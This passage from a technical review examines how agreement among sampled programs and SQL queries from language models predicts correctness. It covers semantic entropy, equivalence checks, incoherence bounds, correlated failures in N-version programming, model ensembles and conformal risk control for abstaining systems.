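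They also used the score to decide when to withhold an answer, counting a program as correct if it passed more than 90 per cent of the tests. The decision was right for 81.2 per cent of answers with probability weights and 77.8 per cent with equal weights, compared with 36.5 per cent when it relied on the model's probability alone. They report that the system wrongly accepted 0.01 per cent of answers, but the benchmark has only 831 problems, so even one wrongly accepted answer would be at least 0.12 per cent. The 0.01 may be a fraction, meaning 1 per cent, which would also make the reported percentages add up to nearly 100.

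### How often a model judge is wrong

Bouchard and colleagues gave their judge instructions that allow some false merges. For Python and Java, they told it to treat "minor variations in edge case handling" as equivalent, but such a variation may be the difference between a correct program and an incorrect one. Their SQL instructions are stricter and require equivalent queries to return the same result on every valid database.

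The judge still gave much better uncertainty scores than DeBERTa, the text-entailment model that put most programs in one class. Across the five code-generating models, the AUROC of entropy on Java was 0.63 to 0.70 with the judge and 0.48 to 0.56 with DeBERTa. On SQL, it was 0.67 to 0.84 with the judge and 0.47 to 0.58 with DeBERTa. But CodeBLEU, a similarity measure that compares the text, syntax and data flow of programs, did about as well as the judge on Java, at 0.66 to 0.69.

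Bouchard and colleagues checked the judge's classes against test results and found that false merges were rare. To estimate false splits, they looked at Python programs that gave identical outputs on the tests. Of these, 10.3 per cent of the programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.9 per cent of those by GPT-4o-mini fell outside the judge's largest class. For SQL, 45.1 and 42.4 per cent of correct queries, respectively, fell outside the largest class. These figures are upper limits, because the tests may have missed real differences.

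Splits on that scale can raise the entropy considerably. If eleven equivalent queries are split into a class of six and five classes of one, the entropy is 1.42 nats instead of zero. If the other five form a single class, it is 0.69 nats.

Bouchard and colleagues argue that the splits did not harm the ranking, because the AUROC on SQL was still 0.745 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.840 for GPT-4o-mini. But they did not recompute these values with corrected classes, so the AUROC could have been higher without the splits. Splits harm the ranking when they fall mainly on requests for which the model writes the same correct query in several styles, but not when they raise the entropy of every request equally.

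The choice of judge had a smaller effect. When GPT-4o-mini replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge of SQL written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the AUROC of entropy fell from 0.745 to 0.711. The AUROC of the share of candidates judged equivalent to the displayed query fell more, from 0.702 to 0.637, possibly because that share depends directly on individual verdicts.

Bouchard and colleagues suggest that a small model could learn to predict the entropy from the code-generating model's internal activity, which would avoid both the sampling and the judge. In *When Uncertainty Isn’t Enough*, Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues tested existing predictors of this kind, called semantic entropy probes, on three small code models and found only a weak correlation with correctness. The best of the five methods they tried was asking the model whether its answers were correct, using several samples.

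### Generated inputs and time limits

For each problem, Ravuri and Amarasinghe pooled 50 programs from GPT-4o with 50 from Claude 3 Haiku and used top-class mass as the confidence score. They tested the system on 212 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest tasks. At one threshold, it answered 36.8 per cent of the problems with an error rate of 2 per cent. At a stricter threshold, it answered 15.6 per cent without an error.

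These results are less conclusive than they look, because Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose the thresholds on the same problems they tested on. Also, 15.6 per cent of 212 is only 33 problems. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, 33 answers without an error would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 9 per cent.

They also prove that when the sample is large, the observed share of a class is very unlikely to be much higher than its true share. This result accounts for random variation in sampling programs. It does not show that the programs in the class are correct, or that they agree on inputs the model did not write.

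Slow programs were a common cause of failure. In 52 of the 219 problems examined, the programs in the largest class used a valid approach but exceeded the benchmark's time limit. The method for comparing programs ignored running time, even though the benchmark's definition of correctness included it.

Ren and colleagues put the agreement rates of all pairs of programs in a matrix, divide it by the number of programs, and compute an entropy from its eigenvalues. If every pair agrees either fully or not at all, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of programs in each equivalence class, so the result is semantic entropy. They rescale the entropy so that 0 means full agreement and 1 means none.

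Two programs that both time out on an input count as disagreeing on it. This avoids some false merges, but it can also separate identical programs. If 100 copies of one program time out on 5 of 20 inputs, the rescaled entropy is 0.37 instead of zero. Ren and colleagues observed a case like this, in which a model repeatedly solved a counting problem by checking every number of a given length. That method is correct but very slow for long numbers, and the uncertainty score was high. They defend the high score by arguing that a program that cannot finish in reasonable time is unreliable anyway. Under a definition of equivalence that ignores running time, however, separating these programs is a false split.

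### Giving credit for partial agreement

A graded score can limit the effect of a false split. For each pair of classes, He, Sharma and David multiply the two shares by the distance between the classes, roughly the fraction of inputs on which they differ, and then add up the results. A second version adds up only the distances between the displayed program's class and each other class, weighted by the other class's share.

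In the digit-replacement task, the two classes have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and a distance of 0.1, so the first score is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.016. In another task, the candidates also split eight to two, but the classes differ on every input and both are wrong, so the score is 0.16. Semantic entropy is 0.50 in both cases. He, Sharma and David present this as evidence that distance carries information about correctness. In the first task, though, the graded score does better because it gives almost no weight to an illegal input. The entropy used by Ren and colleagues similarly falls from 0.50 to 0.14 nats before rescaling.

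The same discount applies to real differences, so a program that fails on one in ten valid inputs counts as nearly equivalent to a correct one.

On average, grading improved the ranking only slightly. For GPT-4o-mini on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, the first graded score had an AUROC of 0.826 and the second 0.844, compared with 0.824 for an entropy score listed in He, Sharma and David's appendix. That entropy score varies with the time limit for running programs, so it evidently uses the same classes.

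### Whether a stricter check ranks programs better

Replacing a very poor check clearly helps, as the results with DeBERTa show, but further improvements have had mixed effects. The AUROC of Ren and colleagues' score rose from 0.681 to 0.782 when they increased the number of inputs from 4 to 20, but He, Sharma and David saw no measurable gain when they went from 10 inputs to 1,000 on a set of 50 problems.

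The two experiments also define success differently. He, Sharma and David count a problem as solved if the first program passes the tests, whereas Ren and colleagues count it as solved if any of the 100 candidates passes. Under the second definition, a problem with only three correct candidates counts as solved, although high uncertainty would be appropriate. Ren and colleagues' score had a higher AUROC than four simpler measures, based on text, embeddings, length or token probabilities, in 26 of 32 comparisons. They did not compare it with ordinary entropy over the same test results, so the gain may come from running the programs rather than from their formula.

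Studies also disagree about how model judges compare with tests. He, Sharma and David report an AUROC of 0.607 for entropy based on a model judge, far below the 0.824 they obtained by running the programs. Bouchard and colleagues report 0.859 for a model judge, although both studies used GPT-4o-mini as the generator and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. The two studies sampled at different temperatures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the choice of judge or its instructions also mattered. He, Sharma and David's baseline figures may also contain an error. For another baseline, their table lists identical AUROCs for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini at every level of difficulty, although GPT-3.5 solved 31 per cent of the problems and GPT-4o-mini solved 49 per cent.

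A more basic problem arises when the same tests both group programs into classes and decide which programs are correct. Suppose a benchmark's only test database is the one in which nobody ordered twice. The plain query is then wrongly labeled correct, and an equivalence check that uses the same database puts it in a class of nine. A stricter check would separate it from the truly correct queries and raise the entropy from 0.325 to 0.898. On this benchmark, that improvement would look like lower confidence in a correct answer. Weak labels can therefore hide the benefit of a stricter check or make the check look harmful, which may help explain why 1,000 inputs did no better than 10.

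He, Sharma and David's main results are partly open to this objection, because they generated their inputs by altering the benchmark's own test inputs. In a control where the generator never saw the benchmark's tests, the AUROC fell by 0.014 to 0.087 across five benchmarks and languages, so most of the signal remained. On LiveCodeBench, however, the advantage of measuring distance from the displayed program almost disappeared. The two graded scores were 0.826 and 0.844 with the benchmark's inputs, but 0.786 and 0.787 without them.

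Bouchard and colleagues' scores avoid this overlap because their judge receives only the programs, not the tests, but their labels still depend on how thorough the tests are. None of the five studies compares classes based on proofs with classes based on tests for the same candidates. A fair comparison would need separate inputs for grouping and labelling, and labelling tests thorough enough to catch the differences that only the stricter check reveals.

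## What disagreement and agreement say about correctness

Even a perfect equivalence check shows only which candidate programs are equivalent. To conclude anything about correctness, one also has to assume something about the request or about how models make mistakes.

### From disagreement to error

The argument from disagreement has two premises:

- The request has one intended function, which gives exactly one right output for each input.
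- Two candidates give different outputs on some legal input.

When two candidate programs return different outputs for the same input, at most one output can be right, so at least one of the programs is wrong on that input. The disagreement alone is not enough to tell which one.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this argument into a measurement. Let f be the intended function, Π₁ and Π₂ two programs sampled independently for the request, and X an input drawn from a distribution that represents expected use. They define

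error E = P(Π₁(X) ≠ f(X)),

incoherence I = P(Π₁(X) ≠ Π₂(X)),

and prove that I ≤ 2E. If Π₁ and Π₂ give different outputs on X, at least one of those outputs differs from f(X). The probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, and here each has probability E. Measuring the error requires the intended function, but measuring incoherence does not. Half the incoherence is therefore a lower limit on the error that anyone can estimate without a correct program.

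In the running example, the ten candidates return three different results on the example database, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The pairwise disagreement rate is 0.54, so on average at least 27 per cent of the candidates are wrong on that database. For a single input, top-class mass gives a stronger lower bound: only one of the three results can be right, so at least 1 − 0.6 = 40 per cent of the candidates are wrong. If the user wants one row per order, the plain query is right and 70 per cent of the candidates are wrong.

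The same proof works if "gives the same output on X" becomes "is equivalent on every input", but no algorithm can compute that version of incoherence for all programs. We can instead estimate incoherence over a distribution of inputs by repeatedly sampling two programs and an input, running both programs on it and comparing the outputs. With 738 repetitions, the estimate is within 0.05 of the true incoherence with 95 per cent confidence. The estimate does not cover inputs that the distribution never produces.

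### How many errors disagreement reveals

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on short Python problems, 426 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. To save money, they sampled ten programs per task and reused them for every comparison. They ran the programs on 1,000 inputs made by altering the benchmarks' test inputs. The table gives percentages averaged over the 16 models.

| Measure | MBPP | HumanEval |
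|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 30.1 | 10.5 |
| Mean incoherence | 12.0 | 5.6 |
| Tasks with some error on which the candidates also disagreed | 68.6 | 66.2 |
| Mean error on tasks without disagreement | 18.7 | 4.7 |

Disagreement thus revealed about two thirds of the tasks with errors. The paper's summary calls this two thirds of incorrect programs, but the measure counts a task if any of its ten programs had an error, even if the program a user would have received was correct. The researchers also report no false positives. That follows from the theorem once each task has a single reference program, so it is not evidence about how often real requests meet the theorem's premise.

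The guaranteed lower limit on error is loose. On MBPP, an incoherence of 12 per cent guarantees only that the error is at least 6 per cent, a fifth of the true figure. Wrong candidates often gave the same wrong output. If they never had, incoherence measured with ten candidates would have been at least 0.9 times the error, but it was 0.4 times the error on MBPP and 0.53 times on HumanEval.

An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), gives results for each model. These are the HumanEval results for five of them, in per cent.

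| Model | Mean error | Tasks with errors that disagreement revealed | Mean error on tasks without disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 21.4 | 92 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 70 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | 7.2 | 75 | 1.8 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3 | 30 | 6.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1 | 28 | 5.3 |

LLaMA 3 8B made more than three times as many errors as Claude 4 Sonnet, but when a model's ten programs agreed, LLaMA's were wrong half as often as Claude's. Claude's programs rarely disagreed, so their agreement added little information. Higher accuracy does not always make agreement less informative, as DeepSeek-Coder R1 shows. A user who switches models therefore can't assume that agreement will be as strong a sign of correctness as it was before.

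Valentin and colleagues also ranked the models by how many tasks showed any disagreement. This ranking correlated with one based on the reference programs at 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, and they conclude that it could replace the reference-based ranking. But ranking by disagreement favours models that repeat their mistakes.

Adding programs revealed more errors than adding inputs. For GPT-4o on MBPP, disagreement revealed 40 per cent of the tasks with errors when there were two programs, 72 per cent with ten and 81 per cent with fifty. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 increased the share only from 68 to 74 per cent. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes sampling more varied, increased it from 54 to 81 per cent.

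### Requests without a single right answer

Valentin and colleagues assume that each task has one deterministic correct function. This excludes tasks that allow several right outputs, such as the earlier example of two routes that tie for shortest. If a model returned each of those routes half the time, incoherence would be 0.5, and the theorem would wrongly put the error at 25 per cent or more.

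Disagreement is harder to interpret when the request is ambiguous. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) discusses an MBPP task that asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. The tests require the largest integer, but returning the largest number of any kind is also a reasonable reading. If the user has one reading in mind, the argument from disagreement still holds, since at most one of the two programs can be what the user wants. But the fault is in the request, and the remedy is to ask the user. If the user has never considered which numbers should count, neither program is wrong until the user decides.

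Some systems treat disagreement as a sign of ambiguity. ClarifyGPT, for example, asks the user a question when the candidates fall into more than one equivalence class. Richter and Papadakis simulated such conversations with GPT-4.1-mini, with a second model that was given the intended program playing the user. On MBPP requests rewritten to be ambiguous, the share of tasks solved rose from 36.4 to 51.3 per cent. With the original wording, it was 75.8 per cent. One reason for the remaining gap is that the questions can only concern differences between candidates. If two candidates share a misreading and differ on an edge case, the model asks about the edge case rather than the misreading.

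### From agreement to correctness

Agreement among several programs is evidence that they are right only if wrong programs rarely make the same mistake.

Engineers relied on this premise long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write versions of the same program, a computer runs them all, and the majority output is used. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that high cost largely confined it to safety-critical systems. People are trying it again now that models have made programs cheap to write.

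*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a common argument for having two versions of a program: testers could run both on many cases and assume that the output was correct whenever the versions agreed. Some systems used two versions more cautiously, acting on disagreement without treating agreement as proof that the output was correct. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, for example, signals turned red if two control programs gave different results.

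Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs written independently need not fail independently. Let θ(x) be the share of programs in some population that fail on input x. A program chosen at random fails on a random input with probability

p = E[θ(X)],

where E[·] now stands for an average over inputs. For a fixed input x, two programs chosen independently both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

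P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = p² + Var(θ(X)).

The last step follows from the definition of variance. If failures were independent, the result would be p² alone, so failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose programs fail on 1 per cent of inputs on average, but all the failures occur on a difficult 2 per cent, where each program independently has an even chance of failing. Two programs then fail together with probability 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005. Assuming independence across all inputs would give 0.01² = 0.0001, which is 50 times too low. A majority vote does not help. On a difficult input, the majority of any odd number of programs is wrong half the time, so the vote is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, the same as a single program. If the chance of failure on those inputs were 0.6, adding voters would make the system worse.

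Eckhardt and Lee's model counts two programs as failing together whenever both are wrong on the same input, even if their wrong outputs differ. The joint failure rate is therefore an upper limit on how often two programs give the same wrong output. If the wrong outputs in the example were spread evenly over five values, two programs would give the same wrong output on 0.1 per cent of inputs instead of 0.5 per cent.

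The formula applies directly to candidates from a language model because they are independent draws from one distribution. For whole programs, x is a request and θ(x) is the share of the model's candidates that are wrong for it. Ten candidates can all be wrong because the model nearly always misinterprets the request, even though none influenced another.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

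Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how difficulty varies, so they worked with hypothetical distributions. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 programs, which students at two universities wrote from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After passing 200 random tests, it ran on a million more. For each test, Knight and Leveson compared each program's 241 true-or-false results with those of a separate program they had good reason to trust.

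The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the number that independence predicts, and eight failed together on two of those tests. Based on the published counts, two programs picked at random failed together on about 13 tests in a million on average. Squaring the average failure rate gives 0.5 in a million.

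About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and some students checked the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if that angle is either 180 degrees or zero, but more than one student forgot about zero. Because the programs used different algorithms overall, this mistake made one of them fail on 231 tests and another on only 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those tests.

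Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they tested, and the programs were short. Proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their result means that a calculation that assumes versions fail independently can greatly overstate the benefit of adding more, though extra versions can still be useful.

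### When every candidate makes the same mistake

Richter and Papadakis measured how often all the candidate programs for a request agree on a wrong behaviour, which they call detrimental semantic collapse. They sampled ten programs per task from each of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, and grouped the programs by their outputs on the benchmark's test inputs. They counted a task as a collapse if all ten programs fell into one group and none passed the tests. Depending on the model, this happened on 10 to 16 per cent of MBPP tasks and 18 to 32 per cent of recent LiveCodeBench problems. On HumanEval, the rate was just over 3 per cent.

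Making the benchmarks' requests vaguer while keeping the same tests made detrimental collapse up to 5.5 times as common on MBPP and up to 3.7 times as common on HumanEval. On LiveCodeBench, it stayed the same or fell slightly. Its problems include example inputs and outputs, which partly make up for the missing details.

For GPT-4.1-mini, the published figures also show how often agreement was misleading. The last column divides the third by the second.

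| Vaguer requests | All ten agree, % of tasks | All ten agree and are wrong, % of tasks | Wrong when all ten agree, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3 | 23.0 | 46 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1 | 32.3 | 58 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1 | 49.7 | 87 |
| HumanEval | 76.2 | 11.0 | 14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.3 | 31.9 | 60 |

On four of the five sets, unanimous candidates were wrong about half the time or more. The MBPP figures partly reflect how the researchers made the requests vague, because no program can meet contradictory requirements and a model has no access to a deleted requirement. The model could still have produced candidates that followed different readings, which would have warned the user, but it did not do so for more than half of these tasks.

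A better equivalence check would not solve this problem. In the MBPP task about mixed lists, the model kept returning the largest number of any kind. A perfect prover would confirm that these candidates are equivalent, and the correct entropy would be zero. In the running example, if the shop keeps cancelled orders in its table and the user doesn't want to count them, the `DISTINCT` and `IN` queries are provably equivalent and both wrong.

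Some of the measured collapse may come from weak checking. When the researchers replaced the benchmark's inputs with 1,000 generated ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's collapse rate on the vaguer LiveCodeBench problems fell by almost half. Many candidates that had seemed equivalent therefore differed on some input, although some of those inputs may not have been legal. On the vaguer MBPP and HumanEval requests, the rate stayed about the same or rose slightly.

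### Taking more samples

Sampling more programs makes complete agreement less likely. For GPT-4.1-mini on LiveCodeBench, detrimental collapse fell from 52 per cent of problems with five samples to 32 per cent with ten and 26 per cent with 25. On HumanEval, it was 3 per cent with either ten or 25 samples. A higher temperature also helped a little, without extra computation.

These figures overstate the benefit for an uncertainty score. If 24 of 25 candidates share a wrong behaviour and one differs, the task no longer counts as collapsed, but its entropy is only 0.17 nats and its top-class mass is 0.96, so the answer would still pass most thresholds.

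Ruling out rare behaviours is also expensive. A user needs about 300 agreeing samples to be 95 per cent confident that all other behaviours together have a probability below 1 per cent, by the same reasoning that gives 299 test inputs for a 1 per cent difference. Richter and Papadakis estimate that drawing this many samples for each of the 378 MBPP tasks would cost $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten samples per task. Even then, the user would know only that the model almost always writes programs that behave like the samples.

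### Asking for deliberately different programs

SeQLean pairs a fast query with a readable one, which should make shared mistakes less likely. Gadgil and colleagues argue that two equivalent translations can be incorrect only if both are wrong in exactly the same way, which they consider unlikely. They therefore treat a proof of equivalence as strong evidence that both are correct, although their tests did not check this.

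The strength of this evidence depends on where mistakes arise. A model that writes a query in two different ways may not repeat a slip in a join. But both prompts contain the same request and table descriptions, so a misreading can affect both translations. In the earlier chemical sites example, a fast query and a readable one could both rely on the location column that the organisation had stopped filling in. Knight and Leveson's students likewise used different algorithms and still forgot the same case.

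Gadgil and colleagues also propose comparing a translation with a looser query. If a user asks for the eligible voters in a constituency, the system can separately request everyone aged 18 or over and try to prove that the second result always contains the first. This could expose a missing age condition even if both original translations left it out, because the check adds the fact that voters must be at least 18. Someone has to know that fact and think to use it, and the model has to translate the looser query correctly.

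### Combining different models

Different models may find different requests difficult. For programs from two models A and B, Eckhardt and Lee's derivation gives

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the models tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails. Suppose each model has its own difficult 2 per cent of inputs, on which half of its programs fail. If the two sets of inputs don't overlap, the models never fail together. If a quarter of each set overlaps, they fail together on 0.125 per cent of inputs, which is 12.5 times the 0.01 per cent expected if their failures were independent.

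Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a score called ensemble semantic entropy in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*. It averages the class shares of several models and computes the entropy of the result. The score equals the average of the models' own entropies plus a term for how much their class shares differ. If one model always gives one wrong behaviour and another always gives a different one, each has an entropy of zero, but the combined entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. The combined entropy is also 0.69 if one model is always right and the other always gives the same wrong behaviour, so adding a weak model can cause false alarms. If both models always make the same mistake, the combined entropy is zero.

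Wei and colleagues sampled six programs per problem from the easy part of LiveCodeBench. Among problems on which at least three of the six were wrong, at least five behaved in the same wrong way on 31 per cent for GLM4-9B and 49 per cent for Qwen3-8B. When three programs came from each model, the figure was 6 per cent. It was bound to be lower, because a mixed set can contain five matching programs only if both models make the same mistake. The 6 per cent is therefore direct evidence that the two models share errors.

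The gain in the uncertainty score depended on the pair. The table shows the correlation between entropy and the average share of hidden tests passed, with values closer to −1 being better. All figures weight the candidates equally.

| Pair | First model alone | Second model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B | −0.674 | −0.737 | −0.740 |
| gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.596 | −0.668 | −0.712 |
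| Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B | −0.686 | −0.674 | −0.704 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | −0.669 | −0.596 | −0.675 |

Wei and colleagues emphasise how much each pair improves on its first model, and this improvement is larger when the two models come from different families. But GLM4-9B did almost as well alone as when paired with Qwen3-8B. The comparison is also imperfect because the correctness figure for a pair covers both models' programs, while the figure for a single model covers only its own.

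The effect was larger when the researchers used the score to accept or reject answers. With the threshold set to let through 5 per cent of the wrong answers, they accepted between 18 and 41 per cent of the right answers using a single model's entropy, and between 49 and 72 per cent using the ensemble's, across the three models tested. The paper's headline figure, a 53.4 per cent improvement in accuracy, is a relative gain close to the best of the three results. The other two were 28.5 and 37.8 per cent.

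Text-to-SQL offers a more favourable example of agreement across systems. On the BIRD questions where Klopfenstein and colleagues found that all ten systems' queries differed from the reference query, the reference was usually wrong. However, all those queries had already returned the same result as the reference on the database shipped with BIRD, so the sample excluded any misreading of a question, shared or not, that changed the result there.

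## Error guarantees for text-to-SQL systems that may decline to answer

A text-to-SQL system can abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, for example by passing the question to a person. A higher threshold avoids more wrong answers but also withholds more right ones. Conformal risk control uses labelled questions to choose a threshold that keeps the expected rate of wrong answers below a chosen limit.

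### Choosing the threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed the method for any bounded loss that never rises as a system becomes more cautious. For abstention, the loss is 1 if the system answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on n labelled questions when the system answers only at a confidence of λ or more. For a limit α, the threshold is the smallest λ for which

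n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If W(λ) is the number of wrong answers among the labelled questions, the left-hand side is simply (W(λ) + 1)/(n + 1).

Suppose a system has 99 labelled questions and an error limit of 10 per cent. It samples ten candidate queries for each question and uses top-class mass as its confidence.

| Lowest top-class mass answered | Questions answered | Wrong answers, W | (W + 1)/100 |
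|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40 | 3 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 52 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 61 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 14 | 0.15 |
| Any | 99 | 33 | 0.34 |

The method chooses 0.8. If no threshold met the condition, the system would abstain on every question.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the system gets the next question wrong. If someone also knew the right answer to that question, they could choose the lowest threshold that gives at most ten wrong answers among all 100. The system would then answer the new question wrongly with a probability of at most 10 per cent, provided that question is equally likely to be any of the 100. The actual threshold allows at most nine wrong answers among the 99 labelled questions, and therefore at most ten among all 100, so it is at least as high as that lowest threshold. Raising a threshold never adds wrong answers, so the 10 per cent limit also holds for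 the actual threshold.

This proof requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. It also requires the labelled and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It assumes nothing about the model or the confidence score, so a poor score leads to more abstention but does not invalidate the guarantee. However, the guarantee limits answers that would be *labelled* wrong, so it protects users only if the labels are correct.

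The limit also applies on average over many possible sets of labelled questions, not to each set. In one test on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10 per cent. The loss averaged 9.87 per cent over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the limit.

### Wrong answers among all questions or among those answered

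The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. In the example, the system answers 61 of 99 questions and gets 9 wrong, which is 9.1 per cent of all questions but 14.8 per cent of the answers the user sees.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system can stay within its error limit even when every answer it gives is wrong. As a control, the researchers paired each question with the schema of an unrelated database, and one of their models then got no question right. With a limit of 10 per cent, the system still answered 9.8 per cent of the questions, and it met the limit because the limit applied to wrong answers as a share of all questions.

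A user may prefer to limit selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong. But raising the threshold can increase this share. If a system gives 40 answers, three of them wrong, and a higher threshold removes 20 correct ones, the share rises from 7.5 to 15 per cent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail badly for losses like this. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. The first shows that the choice of threshold is stable if the loss never rises as the threshold increases, and the second shows that this stability gives the guarantee.

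Limiting selective risk can also require a great deal of abstention. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a model is wrong on a share μ of questions, and at most a share α of its answers may be wrong, it must abstain on at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of the questions whenever μ exceeds α. Even with a perfect confidence score, the model has correct answers to only 1 − μ of the questions. These must make up at least 1 − α of the answers given, so it can answer at most (1 − μ)/(1 − α) of the questions. A model that is wrong 55 per cent of the time must therefore abstain on at least half of them to meet a 10 per cent limit.

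### How well agreement predicts a correct query

A system has to abstain more often when its confidence score is worse at separating correct queries from incorrect ones. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2026) compared confidence scores for four models on Spider and BIRD. Execution agreement, the share of sampled queries that return the same result, was the best of the scores that need only the model's output. Asking a model how confident it was did little better than guessing in many cases.

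Token probabilities did better when the researchers adapted them to SQL by ignoring optional keywords and adding up the probabilities of interchangeable forms, such as `select` and `SELECT`. Multiplying the resulting probabilities gave a better AUROC than execution agreement for all four models on both benchmarks. Averaging them worked best on BIRD but did worse than execution agreement on Spider, so the best formula depends on the kind of query.

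Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, tested 800 BIRD questions, of which GPT-4o-mini answered 45 per cent correctly. Execution agreement among eight samples predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.613, compared with 0.675 for agreement on the exact text of the query. Even with the text-based score, no threshold kept selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, within a limit of 20, 30 or 40 per cent. Combining model judges from two providers raised the AUROC to 0.822. With a limit of 30 per cent, a combined score allowed the system to answer 27 per cent of the questions, and 24 per cent of those answers were wrong. A version with a formal guarantee could answer questions only when the limit was 40 per cent.

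In October 2026, Venkat and Anjali audited their own company's confidence score and reported similar results for a newer model, GPT-5.1. They sampled five answers per question.

| Study | Benchmark | AUROC of execution agreement | Best alternative or combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entezari Maleki and colleagues | Spider | 0.63–0.72 | 0.65–0.80, SQL-aware token probabilities |
| Entezari Maleki and colleagues | BIRD | 0.66–0.76 | 0.78–0.83, SQL-aware token probabilities |
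| Richardson | BIRD | 0.61 | 0.82, judges from two providers |
| Venkat and Anjali | BIRD, two runs | 0.72 and 0.74 | 0.77 in both, agreement averaged with a judge |
| Venkat and Anjali | Spider | 0.75 | 0.85, agreement, a judge and a second model |

Checking whether samples agree missed many errors. In Venkat and Anjali's study, at least four of the five samples agreed on 40 of the 73 wrong Spider answers.

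Their results also depended on how they decided which answers were correct. On one run of BIRD answers, accuracy was 54 per cent when query results were compared with those of the reference query, 73 per cent with a model judge, and 83 per cent with a later version of that judge. Both judge figures exclude some unclear cases. On the same 983 Spider answers, the AUROC of agreement was 0.749 with the model judge's labels and 0.639 with labels from comparing query results.

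### Changing only the equivalence check

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues measured how the choice of equivalence check affects an error guarantee. They used 508 questions from Spider-Realistic, a reworded part of Spider, and four open models specialised in SQL. For each question, a model wrote 50 candidates, and the system answered with a query from the largest equivalence class if the top-class mass reached the threshold. They set the threshold on a random half of the questions, with an error limit of 10 per cent, and measured errors on the other half. They repeated this for 200 splits and three sets of samples per model.

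This system uses the equivalence check both to group the candidates and to label an answer correct if it matches the reference query. Researchers commonly use the shipped database for both. Liu and colleagues compared this with a distilled test suite, a collection of databases built to expose differences that a single database misses. The suite had 24 to 59 databases for each of the 19 schemas, in addition to the shipped ones.

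They first measured how often queries that differ return the same result on the shipped databases. They made single small edits to Spider's reference queries, such as dropping a condition or flipping a comparison, and kept the 832 edited queries whose results changed on at least one database in the suite. On the shipped database, 7.0 per cent of these edited queries returned the same result as the original. They also found 688 pairs of reference queries that answer different questions but return identical results on the shipped database. Only three of those pairs also returned identical results across the whole suite.

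The table shows wrong answers as a percentage of all questions. The first two columns of figures cover the same answers, which were selected with the shipped database and then labelled in two ways. The last two columns are for a system that uses the suite for both grouping and labelling.

| Model | Labelled with the shipped database | Labelled with the suite | Suite used throughout | Fall in questions answered, points |
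|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-32B | 9.81 | 20.04 | 9.66 | 17.0 |
| Kwai-14B | 9.97 | 18.05 | 9.76 | 13.9 |
| Omni-32B | 9.48 | 18.99 | 9.41 | 14.1 |
| XiYan-32B | 9.84 | 12.95 | 10.05 | 4.9 |

The error rate under the suite was 3.11 to 10.23 points higher than the reported rate. The range widens to 2.73 to 10.23 points if we include a second set of tests, in which the labelled and new questions came from different databases. Because the suite includes the shipped database, its error rate could not have been lower than the reported rate, so only the size of the difference is informative.

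These results do not contradict the theorem. When Liu and colleagues used the same labels to set the threshold and measure errors, the average error rate stayed close to 10 per cent. The assumption that an answer labelled correct is correct did not hold.

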